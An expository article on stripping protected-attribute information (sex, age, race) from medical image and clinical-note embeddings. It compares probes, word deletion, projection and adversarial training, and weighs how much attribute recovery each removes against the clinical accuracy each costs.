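# Removing protected-attribute information from medical embeddings: what it costs in clinical accuracy

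## Embeddings, probes and the two quantities being compared

Debiasing a medical embedding means removing information about a patient's protected attributes while keeping the clinical information. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a note, a scan or a whole patient. Protected attributes are characteristics, such as sex, age and race, on which decisions should not improperly depend. Researchers often build diagnostic tools on embeddings instead of raw scans, so the tools can use whatever the embeddings reveal about a patient, which often includes these attributes. Researchers who try to remove an attribute usually report how much harder it becomes to recover and how much worse the clinical prediction becomes. Both are changes in the same kind of score, but comparing them takes care.

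### One embedding, two small models

Most of these embeddings come from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data so that others can reuse it for many tasks. Given a chest X-ray, it returns a fixed number of values. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) uses a version of the biomedical model BiomedCLIP that returns 512 values and a version of the radiology model RAD-DINO that returns 768.

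The user then freezes the foundation model, leaving its weights unchanged, and trains a much smaller model on its output. Sometimes freezing is the only option. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* describes a model that outsiders can reach only through a programming interface, which returns features for the images they submit but doesn't let them alter the network. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related arrangement between hospitals, in which one institution computes the embeddings and shares them instead of the images, and the recipients fit small models to them. A clinical model of this kind is trained on the embeddings of patients with known diagnoses. Training finds weights that turn each embedding into a score for a condition such as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung).

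A researcher builds a probe in the same way, with the same patients and embeddings, but trains it to predict the patient's sex or race. If the probe succeeds on patients who were not in its training data, the embedding contains the attribute, whether or not any clinical model uses it.

### Why the attributes are there

Medical embeddings can contain information about age and sex even when nobody trains the model to include it. A foundation model has to keep what distinguishes one image from another, and bodies differ by age and sex. Ultrasound shows such differences in the heart, and in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted both attributes from heart ultrasound videos at more than one institution. Brain scans also contain this kind of information. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026), a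 simple classifier recovered sex from the embeddings of five models that had not been trained to predict it. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 0.68 to 0.95 depending on the model and dataset, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race directly from medical images, which was a surprise because radiologists had widely assumed that scans do not show it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks that reached an AUC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms. The chest X-ray and CT results held up on datasets not used in training.

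Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the cause and mostly failed to find it. Body-mass index alone predicted race at 0.55, diagnosis labels at no more than 0.61, and breast density at 0.54. A model combining age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The signal survived in images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays, and in most cases one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. They concluded that removing race from medical images could prove impossible because they could not locate the signal.

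That result concerned networks trained for the purpose. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) later froze CheXzero, a chest X-ray model trained without demographic labels, and fitted a linear probe. The AUC was 0.92 for sex, 0.94 for identifying patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for identifying Black patients. On the same balanced set of 480 images, three radiologists did only marginally better than guessing on race. *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings* reports that insurance type can also be predicted from chest X-ray embeddings.

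Protected attributes are harder to predict from some embeddings than others, so the amount of information to remove has to be measured for each one. In the heart ultrasound work, race prediction was poor, did not carry over well between institutions, and seemed to rely on other conditions that differ between racial groups. In *Can we generate portable representations for clinical time series data using LLMs?* (2026), gender classifiers trained on several kinds of embedding each predicted the same gender for every patient.

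Written notes can also reveal race through indirect clues. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, deleted explicit mentions of race from nursing notes from a Boston and a New York hospital, and could still distinguish Black from White patients with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.78. Some of the clues were conditions more common in Black patients, such as sickle cell anaemia, and others were habits of care and of writing. Mentions of bruising and redness were associated with White patients, and nurses mentioned a husband more often for married White women than for married Black women. Forty-two physicians could not accurately guess race from the same redacted notes. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) points to similar clues in text that language models generate from clinical records. Explicit race terms were rare in that text, and other illnesses, social history, medications and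 patterns of care probably carried the signal.

### Reading a probe's score

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who does not, counting a tie as half. The same definition applies to a probe, with "is female" replacing "has the condition". A score unrelated to the label has an average AUC of 0.5, the chance level, however rare or common the positives are.

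A probe's score is informative only when measured on held-out patients, whose records the probe did not see in training. A flexible probe can memorise its training set, and some removal methods guarantee that a probe will fail on the data used to fit them. After LEACE, a closed-form method for hiding an attribute from linear probes, an optimally fitted linear probe always scores exactly 0.5 on that data, which He and colleagues point out is no evidence about new patients. The data must also be split by patient rather than by image, because one person may have many X-rays and a probe could otherwise succeed by recognising the person.

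A linear probe multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results, so it can detect an attribute only if the groups separate along a single direction. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can also detect combinations, such as one value that is high in women only when another is low.

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, show how much this matters. They tested six models that had learned by matching medical images to text, in the manner of the general-purpose model CLIP. On each one's embeddings they trained a linear probe, a network with one hidden layer, and a nearest-neighbours probe, which labels a patient according to the most similar embeddings. They kept all of a patient's images on one side of the split. These are the mean AUCs for race:

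| Model | Nearest neighbours | Linear | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| BioViL | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| BioViL-T | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| CheXzero | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The two simpler probes detected no race information in BioViL's embeddings, but the neural network scored 0.70. The difference was larger for sex in MedCLIP, where the linear probe scored 0.59 and the network 0.94. Some of this may come from poorly fitted probes rather than the shape of the embeddings, since a held-out score of 0.45 is worse than guessing. Either way, a score near 0.5 shows only that one particular probe failed. Plotting the embeddings in two dimensions was no better as a check, since Sourget and colleagues saw no clear pattern by sex, race or age.

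In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) subtracted from chest X-ray embeddings the part that a linear model could predict from a patient's sex or race. A small neural network still recovered sex at 0.97 and race at 0.91 from what remained. Linear probes on the original embeddings had averaged 0.94 and 0.83.

### Three ways to remove an attribute

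*A survey of recent methods for addressing AI fairness and bias* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) sorts biomedical debiasing methods into those that change the data and those that change the training. Embeddings can also be edited after they are computed, leaving the data and training unchanged.

Words can be deleted from the input before it is embedded, though this works only for text and not for scans. The survey cites Minot and colleagues, who removed gender-specific words from health records and obtained fairer classifiers of health conditions. Debiasing gets stronger as the deletion list grows, perhaps from only pronouns and titles to any word that correlates with gender, but a longer list also starts to remove medically useful words. Even a long list can leave information about the attribute in the text. Adam and colleagues also cut area codes, neighbourhoods and hospital names that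 stood in for race from the New York notes, and race could still be predicted with an AUC of 0.78.

Adversarial training works while the representation is still forming. An encoder produces the embedding, a clinical network predicts the disease from it, and a further network, the adversary, tries to predict the attribute. Training adjusts the adversary to succeed. It adjusts the encoder to help the clinical network and to make the adversary fail, typically by minimising

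clinical loss − λ × adversary's loss

where λ is the debiasing strength. At zero the adversary has no influence, and as λ grows the encoder gives up more clinical accuracy for the sake of hiding the attribute. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, note that an adversary has limited capacity, so the hiding is only approximate, and a better probe trained afterwards may succeed where the adversary failed. The method also needs something to train, either the foundation model itself or an extra network on top of it.

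Projection edits embeddings that already exist. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) uses a simple version, which subtracts the average embedding of patients under 60 from the average embedding of patients aged 60 or over to get a direction that runs from young to old. If x is an embedding and d is that direction scaled to length one, the edited embedding is x − (x·d)d, which gives the two groups the same average. A new clinical model is then trained on the edited embeddings. LEACE is also a projection method, designed to change the embeddings as little as possible. Removing more directions, or a larger fraction of the component along each one, makes the edit stronger. Projection takes little compute and works even when the foundation model can't be retrained, but its guarantee covers only linear probes. Sharma found that a small neural network could still recover age after linear erasure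 had passed its linear checks.

### Putting both changes on one scale

Percentage changes in AUC are misleading because chance performance is 0.5, not 0. In *Data Encoding For Healthcare Data Democratisation and Information Leakage Prevention*, Thakur, Zhu and colleagues (2023) scrambled intensive-care records before training, partly to stop models from leaking patient details. On one database, their better method lowered the performance of mortality models by 3.5% and that of gender probes by 20%. The 20% figure understates how much predictive power the gender probes lost. Probes for patients' other disorders, for example, fell by 12.5%, from an AUC of about 0.7 to roughly 0.61, and so lost about 44% of their original 0.2 margin above chance.

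Two normalised shares allow for this:

share of recovery removed = (probe AUC before − probe AUC after) ÷ (probe AUC before − 0.5)

share of clinical discrimination lost = (clinical AUC before − clinical AUC after) ÷ (clinical AUC before − 0.5)

Suppose removal lowers a probe's score from 0.90 to 0.60 and a clinical model's from 0.80 to 0.78. Measured from the chance level of 0.50, the probe has lost 0.30 of its original 0.40, or 75% of its recovery of the attribute. The clinical model has lost 0.02 of 0.30, or about 7% of its discrimination. Counting pairs of patients gives the same result for the probe. At 0.90 it ranks 90 of every 100 pairs correctly and 10 wrongly, a net of 80. At 0.60 the net is 20, which is 75% lower.

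The shares are only as reliable as the probe used to calculate them. A linear probe can suggest that a linear projection has removed nearly all the information about an attribute when a neural network can still predict it easily. The share is also unstable when the probe's initial score is close to chance. If that score is 0.55, a change of 0.01 in the score after removal moves the share by 20 percentage points. If the probe scores below 0.5 after removal, the share exceeds 100%, which means only that the probe failed. A 7% loss of discrimination does not mean that 7% of patients are misdiagnosed, because the number of missed diagnoses depends on the clinic's threshold and on how common the disease is.

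### Why removal should cost something

If a disease affects 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones, and a hospital has equal numbers of each, age group alone ranks sick patients above healthy ones with an AUC of about 0.66. A clinical model that can read age from the embedding can therefore reach this AUC without using any signs of the disease. Removing age lowers the model's AUC, unless the signs of disease are clear enough to rank patients equally well without it.

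If an embedding carries no trace of the group, any yes-or-no classifier built on it must flag both groups at the same rate. Zhao and Gordon proved that its error rates in the two groups then add up to at least the difference in how common the disease is. In the example, a perfect test would flag 30% of the older patients and 10% of the younger ones. A classifier that flags both groups equally has error rates that add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. Partial removal reduces this conflict with accuracy but does not eliminate it. For linear erasure, He and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the loss in AUC.

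The measured losses fit the argument fairly well. Kim and colleagues removed 24 patient characteristics one at a time from the embeddings of six models and averaged the loss in AUC over ten chest findings. Removing sex, the easiest characteristic to recover, lowered AUC by less than 0.001. Removing heart failure, which was harder to recover, at 0.77, lowered it by 0.018. The strength of the statistical link between a characteristic and a finding explained about half of the variation in the loss, and how well the embedding encoded the characteristic explained less than one percentage point more.

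Another possible explanation for such losses is that removing age from a retinal photograph also removes signs of glaucoma, since ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc. Sharma tested this by pairing each diseased patient with a healthy one of similar age, and of the same sex where numbers allowed, so that demographics no longer predicted the diagnosis. In one small glaucoma dataset, removing age and sex had lowered AUC by up to 0.09, but the loss was no longer detectable among 79 pairs matched on age. Where there were enough patients to match on both age and sex, no loss exceeded 0.005, the smallest difference the test could detect. Much of the lost accuracy had therefore probably come from the make-up of the patient sample, and might never have been available at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

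### Recovery, accuracy and fairness

Neither share measures fairness between groups, which requires the clinical model's decisions and the patients' true diagnoses but no probe. In their CheXzero study, Yang and colleagues measured how often the model called sick patients healthy in each group. The difference in this rate between two groups is the underdiagnosis gap. Competing definitions of fairness include demographic parity, which requires a model to flag each group at the same rate, and accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates. A perfect diagnostic test satisfies accuracy parity but fails demographic parity when the disease is more common in one group. Completely removing an attribute forces demographic parity but does not guarantee equal error rates.

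An embedding can also contain an attribute that a clinical model doesn't use, so Sourget and colleagues warn against concluding from recovery alone that the model relies on it. Kim and colleagues found that three measures did not change together on the same embeddings: how well an attribute could be recovered, how much clinical accuracy fell when it was removed, and how much performance differed between groups. In their clinical models, AUC differed by an average of 0.071 between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups. Removing the linear signal of race left this gap at 0.070. Removing the signal of heart failure and atrial fibrillation, two conditions that correlate with race, widened it to 0.079, because losing cardiac information hurt predictions more in some groups than in others.

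## Patient notes with gendered words removed

Deleting gendered words is the most direct way to debias clinical notes. In *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021) deleted more and more gendered words from hospital notes, and at each level trained separate classifiers to predict the patient's gender and diagnoses. Deleting a small amount removed most of the gender signal and barely affected diagnosis prediction. Removing the rest of the signal required deleting so much text that diagnosis prediction got worse too.

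The researchers edited the patient notes rather than the model because methods that change the model, such as adversarial training, can leave proxies for gender in the text.

### Ranking words by how differently they occur

Minot and colleagues let word counts choose the deletions. They counted how often each word occurred in notes on women and in notes on men, and ranked the words in each set so that the most common word had rank 1. To compare the two rankings they used rank-turbulence divergence, a measure that Dodds, Minot and colleagues had introduced in *Allotaxonometry and rank-turbulence divergence* (2020). If a word has rank r₁ in the women's notes and r₂ in the men's, it contributes

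(α + 1)/α × | 1/r₁^α − 1/r₂^α |^(1/(α + 1))

and the divergence is the sum of these contributions over all words. A word with the same rank in both sets contributes nothing. The setting α decides which words count most. As *A suite of allotaxonometric tools for the comparison of complex systems* (2025) explains, values near 0 bring out rare words and large values bring out the most common ones. Minot and colleagues used 1/3, after checking by eye that it suited their data.

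The table below applies the formula to some of the ranks they published for MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. Ranks are rounded.

| Word | Rank in women's notes | Rank in men's notes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| wife | 5,545 | 246 | 0.73 |
| husband | 495 | 5,114 | 0.53 |
| prostate | 9,436 | 1,577 | 0.35 |
| breast | 1,075 | 4,674 | 0.34 |
| hypothyroidism | 1,240 | 2,920 | 0.24 |
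| coronary | 560 | 349 | 0.22 |
| grandmother | 6,090 | 7,643 | 0.06 |
| cervical | 1,554 | 1,552 | 0.002 |

"Husband" contributes about 240 times as much as "cervical", which can refer to the neck as well as the cervix. Some of the differences come from who talks to the staff. In the doctoral dissertation *Gauge against the machine*, which contains a revised version of the study, Minot (2022) explains that "husband" and "wife" often appear because a spouse gave information about the patient. "Daughter" is more common in women's notes, apparently because daughters more often speak for their mothers.

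Minot and colleagues also ranked words by how strongly the general-purpose language model BERT associated them with one gender. "Hypothyroidism", a condition more common in women, ranked 12th in the notes but 17,831st in BERT, while "cervical" ranked 18,374th in the notes but 7th in BERT. A deletion list based on BERT's associations would therefore have missed some of the strongest clues to patients' gender in the notes.

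The procedure replaces words with spaces in order of their contribution to the divergence, largest first, until the deleted words account for a chosen share of the total, from 10% to 90%. In MIMIC-III, reaching 10% meant deleting 268 words. Minot and colleagues ran this procedure before dividing the notes into training and test sets, so their list is fitted to both. The same list might remove less gender information from another hospital's records.

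### The notes and the classifiers

Minot and colleagues used two datasets. The smaller, n2c2, has about 1,300 documents from a 2014 challenge on removing identifying details from medical records. It had no gender labels, so they made their own. The larger, MIMIC-III, has more than two million documents on 46,520 patients, 44% of them women. Its records come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and cover 2001 to 2012, according to *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026). Minot and colleagues kept nursing notes, physicians' notes and discharge summaries, and removed numbers and dates because a high body weight, for example, could suggest that the patient was a man.

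They used BERT and Clinical BERT, a version of BERT trained further on clinical notes from MIMIC-III. Clinical BERT had therefore already been trained on the same notes with the gendered words still in them. Adam and colleagues, working with the same database a year later, avoided Clinical BERT for this reason and used SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers.

In one test, Minot and colleagues left the models unchanged and predicted gender from the most similar embeddings. In the others, they fine-tuned the models by adding a final layer and adjusting the network for each prediction task. Fine-tuning is a more demanding check than a probe on frozen embeddings because the network can reshape its embeddings to bring out clues that remain in the text. The results therefore show what can be learned from the edited notes, and frozen embeddings of the same notes might reveal less.

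They scored the classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares yes-or-no predictions with the truth. With TP and TN for the numbers of correct positive and negative predictions, and FP and FN for the wrong ones, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0. If the two groups are the same size and errors are split evenly between them, a score of 0.9 means that 95% of predictions are right, and 0.2 means 60%. Because chance is 0, the proportion lost is the drop in score divided by the starting score. This proportion is not interchangeable with one calculated from AUC.

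### Deleting only the obvious words

Before any deletion or fine-tuning, the nearest-neighbour test on n2c2 scored 0.69 with BERT's embeddings and 0.44 with Clinical BERT's. Neither model had been trained to recognise gender. When Minot and colleagues plotted BERT's embeddings in two dimensions, the notes formed visible clusters by gender, unlike the chest X-ray embeddings that Sourget and colleagues later plotted.

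Minot and colleagues then tried the simplest kind of redaction, deleting about 20 hand-picked words. The published list has 18, including "she", "he", "Mrs", "Mr", "woman" and "gentleman". They fine-tuned each model on the notes for one epoch (a single pass through the training data), then repeated the test on the redacted notes with ten epochs.

| Notes and training | BERT | Clinical BERT |
|---|---|---|
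| Original notes, 1 epoch | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Obvious words deleted, 1 epoch | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Obvious words deleted, 10 epochs | 0.88 | 0.56 |

After one epoch of training, the redaction seemed to have removed all information about gender, but with more training BERT predicted gender nearly as accurately as it had from the original notes. The redacted notes still contained clues that took longer to learn than the obvious words. A classifier's failure after brief training is therefore weak evidence that the information has been removed.

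### From 10% to 80% of the difference

The main experiment used MIMIC-III. For the clinical tasks, Minot and colleagues took patients with at least one of the ten most common diagnoses and trained a separate classifier for each diagnosis. The patients without a given diagnosis came from the same group, so each classifier had to distinguish one common illness from others. They did not try to maximize performance, and Clinical BERT's scores were modest before the gendered words were removed.

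| Diagnosis | Women among patients | Score before deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary atherosclerosis | 35% | 0.67 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 43% | 0.53 |
| Diabetes | 43% | 0.53 |
| Congestive heart failure | 47% | 0.51 |
| Hyperlipidaemia | 41% | 0.46 |
| Acute respiratory failure | 46% | 0.43 |
| Oesophageal reflux | 47% | 0.43 |
| Hypertension | 45% | 0.41 |
| Acute kidney failure | 43% | 0.29 |
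| Urinary tract infection | 61% | 0.23 |

Gender classifiers scored above 0.9 on the original notes. Deleting the first 268 words, which accounted for 10% of the divergence, lowered the score to about 0.2. The diagnosis classifiers' scores barely changed. The score for atrial fibrillation among men, for instance, stayed at 0.48.

Deleting more words at first had little effect on the gender classifier or the diagnosis classifiers. The gender score stayed near 0.2 until the deleted words made up nearly 80% of the divergence, when it fell to about 0. Six of the ten diagnosis classifiers also began to get noticeably worse at roughly that point, which suggests that the other four had started to decline earlier. At the heaviest deletion, most of the diagnosis classifiers had lost between 5% and 40% of their original score, so one that began at 0.53 would have ended between 0.50 and 0.32. The urinary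 tract infection classifier lost all its predictive power.

The study is inconsistent about how much was deleted. The procedure goes up to 90% and the text places the breaking point near 80%, but the captions give 70% as the maximum, and one set of performance curves stops at about 60%. It is therefore unclear exactly when the classifiers fail, although most of them clearly tolerated far more than the 10% cut.

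Minot and colleagues also trained a simpler model on 123 diagnoses to test a wider range of illnesses. It weights each word by how often it appears in a note and how rare it is in other notes. Most diagnoses were about as easy to predict after half of the divergence was deleted as before. The size of the change was only weakly related to the share of women among patients with each diagnosis, which ranged from 0% for a history of prostate cancer to 99% for a history of breast cancer.

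These results suggest that the 10% cut removes much of the gender information with little loss of clinical accuracy. But Minot and colleagues report the ten-epoch check only for the short word list on n2c2. The score of 0.2 on MIMIC-III might also have risen with longer training, which would mean the 10% cut removed less gender information than it seemed to.

### Why heavy deletion does damage

The difference between men's and women's notes is spread over many words. "Grandmother" is the 3,517th most gendered word in MIMIC-III, yet it still contributes about a ninth as much to the divergence as "husband". Removing each further 10% of the divergence therefore requires deleting many more words than the previous 10%, and those words differ less and less between the two sets of notes. Note lengths stayed fairly stable up to the 30% level, but beyond that many notes shrank drastically. The classifiers'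 scores may understate the harm from this shrinkage, because the classifiers processed only about the first 512 words or word fragments of a note. Deleting words from a long note brought later text within that limit, which may have made up for some of the loss.

Clinical terms are also among the most gendered words. "Hysterectomy" and "scrotum" rank high because they apply almost entirely to one sex. In a ranking that leaves out pronouns, at least 11 of the top 18 words are clinical, including "ovarian", "osteoporosis", the abbreviation for lupus, and Flomax, a drug often prescribed for prostate problems. "Coronary" ranks 18th, so even the lightest of the 10% steps deletes it. A note contains many other signs of coronary atherosclerosis, which is presumably why the classifier for it still worked after that deletion. Deleting more words removes more of those signs too.

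Light deletion reduced clinical accuracy so little because most of the deleted text was not medical. Removing words such as "she" and "husband" leaves a description of an irregular heartbeat intact. Minot and colleagues found that words in BERT's embeddings fell into two broad clusters, one of everyday English and one of technical terms. The words making up the first 1% of the divergence came from both clusters, but the everyday words occurred far more often and accounted for most of the text removed.

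Urinary tract infection was the exception, and Minot and colleagues suggest that anatomical differences in how it presents may be the reason. Another possible explanation is the ratio of women to men in the sample. In MIMIC-III as a whole, women are 61% of the patients with the infection and 41% of those without it. In a sample with those proportions and equal numbers of patients with and without the infection, a rule that predicted it in every woman and no man would score about 0.20. The trained classifier scored only 0.23, so it may have been doing little more than identifying women. For coronary atherosclerosis, a rule that predicted the disease in every man and no woman would score about 0.13, far below the classifier's 0.67. Removing gender would then eliminate nearly all of the first classifier's score and very little of the second's, even if the notes kept every word about the disease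 itself.

### What later work found in redacted notes

Race has proved harder to delete than gender. Adam and colleagues trained a classifier to predict race and drew their list of explicit racial terms from the words that contributed most to its predictions. After they deleted those terms from MIMIC-III's nursing notes, race could still be predicted with an AUC of 0.83. Also removing common words about skin lowered the AUC to 0.76. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race instead lowered it to 0.73, only about 30% of the way from 0.83 to chance (0.5).

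Their classifier needed only counts of single words, and adding two-word phrases made no real difference. It also scored above 0.7 among patients who shared a diagnosis such as diabetes or hypertension, so different rates of one illness cannot explain the whole signal. Some clues lay in tone. In one test, adding "Loving and caring" to a note on a Black patient switched SciBERT's prediction from Black to White.

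A human reviewer would have trouble catching such clues. The 42 physicians who read some of these notes identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and said about three quarters of their answers were complete guesses. When they claimed to have some idea, they were right 40% of the time.

Two studies from 2026 found that demographic clues also persist in other kinds of text. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, a simple word-based classifier detected clues to race in model-written summaries, and the reference summaries used for training contained such clues too. Cleaning a model's internal representations therefore does not guarantee that its written output stops revealing race. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* examined chatbot conversations rather than medical notes. After every explicit self-disclosure was removed, the language model Llama 3.3 still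 inferred gender with an F1 score of 0.76 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.52 for always naming the more common gender. In at least half of the conversations, the first 5% of the messages was enough for a stable correct answer.

French patient reports provide a partial counterexample. French marks gender in its grammar, and *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) measured how strongly language models' guesses about gender followed stereotypes. The scores hardly changed when the models received only the patient's social circumstances instead of the full report. They fell significantly only when the grammatical markers were removed, so the models had been relying mostly on those markers. This conflicts with the n2c2 result less than it first appears to, because the French study asked language models to guess, whereas Minot and colleagues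 trained theirs on labelled notes, and the subtler clues showed only after ten epochs of that training.

A clinical model may not use the clues that remain. In the revised version of the study, Minot calls the ability to predict gender "potential bias", meaning that a model could discriminate, and makes no claim about actual harm. Adam and colleagues simulated how harm could follow. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults from MIMIC-III and randomly assigned half of them an imaginary condition that called for treatment. They invented treatment decisions that favoured White patients, then trained a model to reproduce those decisions from the condition and the race-redacted notes. When the invented treatment rate was 10 percentage points higher for eligible White patients than for eligible Black patients, the model recommended treatment about 3 points more often for White patients. When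 the invented gap was 30 points, the model's gap was nearly 10 points.

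## A clinical language model trained to hide patient groups

Adversarial training changes the embedding model and leaves the notes intact. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) added an adversary while pretraining a BERT model on hospital notes. They wanted embeddings that revealed little about a patient's gender and suited any clinical task. Clinical classifiers using these embeddings lost almost no accuracy, but a new probe could still predict gender nearly as well as before, and most of the gaps in classifier performance between men and women remained.

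### How the adversary worked

BERT is trained to predict hidden words and to predict whether one passage followed another in the original text. For the second task, it condenses both passages into a single vector, which people often use as the text's embedding. Zhang and colleagues started from SciBERT and continued this training on about two million notes from MIMIC-III, the database that Minot and colleagues also used.

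Training on the notes strengthened the model's associations with gender. Zhang and colleagues gave it sentences based on real notes, such as one about an 82-year-old with hypertension, and compared its scores for male and female words for the patient. These scores differed significantly in two of eight medical topics for SciBERT and in seven for the new model. Hypertension is about equally common in men and women, but 56% of the patients with hypertension in MIMIC-III were men, and the new model favoured male words in sentences about hypertension.

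To counter this, Zhang and colleagues attached two adversaries to the summary vector, one for each passage, since the passages can come from different patients. Each adversary was a three-layer neural network that tried to predict the patient's gender. The loss for each pair of passages was

L = L_adv(a₁(J(h)), z₁) + L_adv(a₂(J(h)), z₂) + L_LM + L_NS

Here h is the summary vector, a₁ and a₂ are the adversaries, z₁ and z₂ are the patients' recorded genders, and L_adv is an adversary's error. L_LM is BERT's error on the hidden words, and L_NS is its error on the order of the passages. J passes h to the adversaries unchanged but multiplies the gradient (the direction in which each weight should move) by −λ on its way back to BERT. This trains BERT to increase the adversaries' errors, and the debiasing strength λ controls how strongly.

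Zhang and colleagues used the two language losses in place of the clinical loss usual in adversarial training, because they wanted embeddings that they could release for any later use. They reported results only for λ = 1, so the experiment gives one point on the trade-off between hiding gender and keeping clinical accuracy.

### Gender was still easy to recover

During training, the adversaries failed to predict patients' protected attributes from BERT's embeddings. But a new neural network, trained afterwards on the finished embeddings, predicted gender with an AUC of 0.867, compared with 0.917 on embeddings from the model trained without adversaries. Since chance is 0.5, the method removed 12% of the above-chance AUC (0.050 of 0.417).

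Zhang and colleagues suspected that the adversaries were too weak for a model as large as BERT, and thought it infeasible to train an adversary of similar size. The choice of layers may also have mattered. The adversaries received only the final layer's summary vector, but the clinical classifiers used the summary vectors of the last four layers. If the gender probe also used all four, adversarial training had never directly targeted three of them.

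### What happened to 57 clinical predictions

One of the 57 tasks was to predict death in hospital from the notes of a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. The other 56 covered 25 conditions and three broad categories, such as "any chronic disease". Zhang and colleagues predicted each outcome twice, once from all of a patient's notes and once from only the first note. They froze both versions of BERT and trained small neural networks on the embeddings.

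The average AUC over the 57 tasks was 0.784 without the adversaries and 0.783 with them, a loss of about 0.4% of clinical discrimination. AUC rose in 25 tasks and fell in 32. The AUC for predicting death fell from 0.867 to 0.860. The largest drop, from 0.668 to 0.597, was for predicting a group of upper respiratory diseases from the first note. Only 2.5% of the patients in that task had one of these diseases, so the estimate is probably noisy.

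The small loss in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the method removed so little of the protected-attribute information. The classifiers also received each patient's age and three illness-severity scores separately from the embeddings. These inputs could have made up for some of the clinical information that the embeddings lost.

### The gaps between groups

Zhang and colleagues then counted the tasks in which performance differed significantly between groups. They gave most weight to recall, the share of sick patients whom the classifier catches, because they considered a missed diagnosis worse than a false alarm. A gap in recall is the same size as the underdiagnosis gap. They also compared how often the classifier flagged each group, whether or not the patients were sick. They repeated the debiasing for language, ethnicity and insurance, with these results:

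| Group compared with other patients | Tasks with a recall gap, before → after | Tasks with a flagging gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Men (compared with women) | 13 → 9 | 25 → 25 |
| English speakers | 7 → 7 | 17 → 20 |
| White patients | 4 → 6 | 22 → 20 |
| Black patients | 5 → 7 | 18 → 24 |
| Hispanic patients | 7 → 6 | 18 → 17 |
| Asian patients | 8 → 7 | 7 → 4 |
| Medicare patients | 33 → 34 | 51 → 49 |
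| Medicaid patients | 20 → 16 | 31 → 32 |
| Privately insured patients | 15 → 14 | 41 → 41 |

The number of tasks in which men and women had different false-alarm rates also stayed at 20. The fall from 13 recall gaps to 9 is weak evidence of improvement. About three of 57 tests would reach significance by chance, and when Zhang and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, the original model had only six recall gaps between men and women. The counts also don't show changes in the size of the gaps, since a gap can shrink by half and remain significant.

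Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial debiasing during pretraining was insufficient for high-stakes medical use. They also doubted that removing all group information was the right goal, because it would force demographic parity even where a disease is more common in one group. They suggested adding the adversary later, while training the model for a particular diagnosis, when it could be used to target equal error rates instead. *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* (2025) still cites the experiment as a sign that better methods are needed.

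The experiment can't show whether successful removal would make diagnoses fairer. If the embeddings had lost all trace of gender, most of the 25 flagging gaps should have disappeared, apart from any that came from age or severity scores, but the net count didn't fall. The result shows that this adversary failed to hide gender, so the other gaps would be expected to persist.

### Correcting the predictions instead

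Another option is to leave gender and race in the embeddings and adjust the model's decisions instead. *Exploring Text Specific and Blackbox Fairness Algorithms in Multimodal Clinical NLP* (Chen, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2020) compared this approach with debiased word embeddings, also on MIMIC-III. The models combined one network for the notes with another for 17 clinical measurements taken over time.

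The notes network used BioWordVec, which assigns each word the same vector in every context. To debias it for gender, Chen and colleagues took sets of words such as "he" and "she" or "son" and "daughter" and projected out the directions that separated them. They did the same for race with sets such as "black", "white" and "asian", then rescaled every edited vector to length one.

The correction to the predictions sets a different decision threshold for each group, with some randomness. It aims for equalized odds, which means that the share of sick patients who are flagged is the same in every group, as is the share of healthy patients who are flagged. It works with any classifier but requires each patient's group as an input.

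Chen and colleagues reported these AUCs for the original and debiased word embeddings:

| Input and task | Original | Debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Notes only, death in hospital | 0.841 | 0.790 |
| Notes only, 25 conditions | 0.771 | 0.831 |
| Notes and measurements, death in hospital | 0.886 | 0.870 |
| Notes and measurements, 25 conditions | 0.829 | 0.854 |

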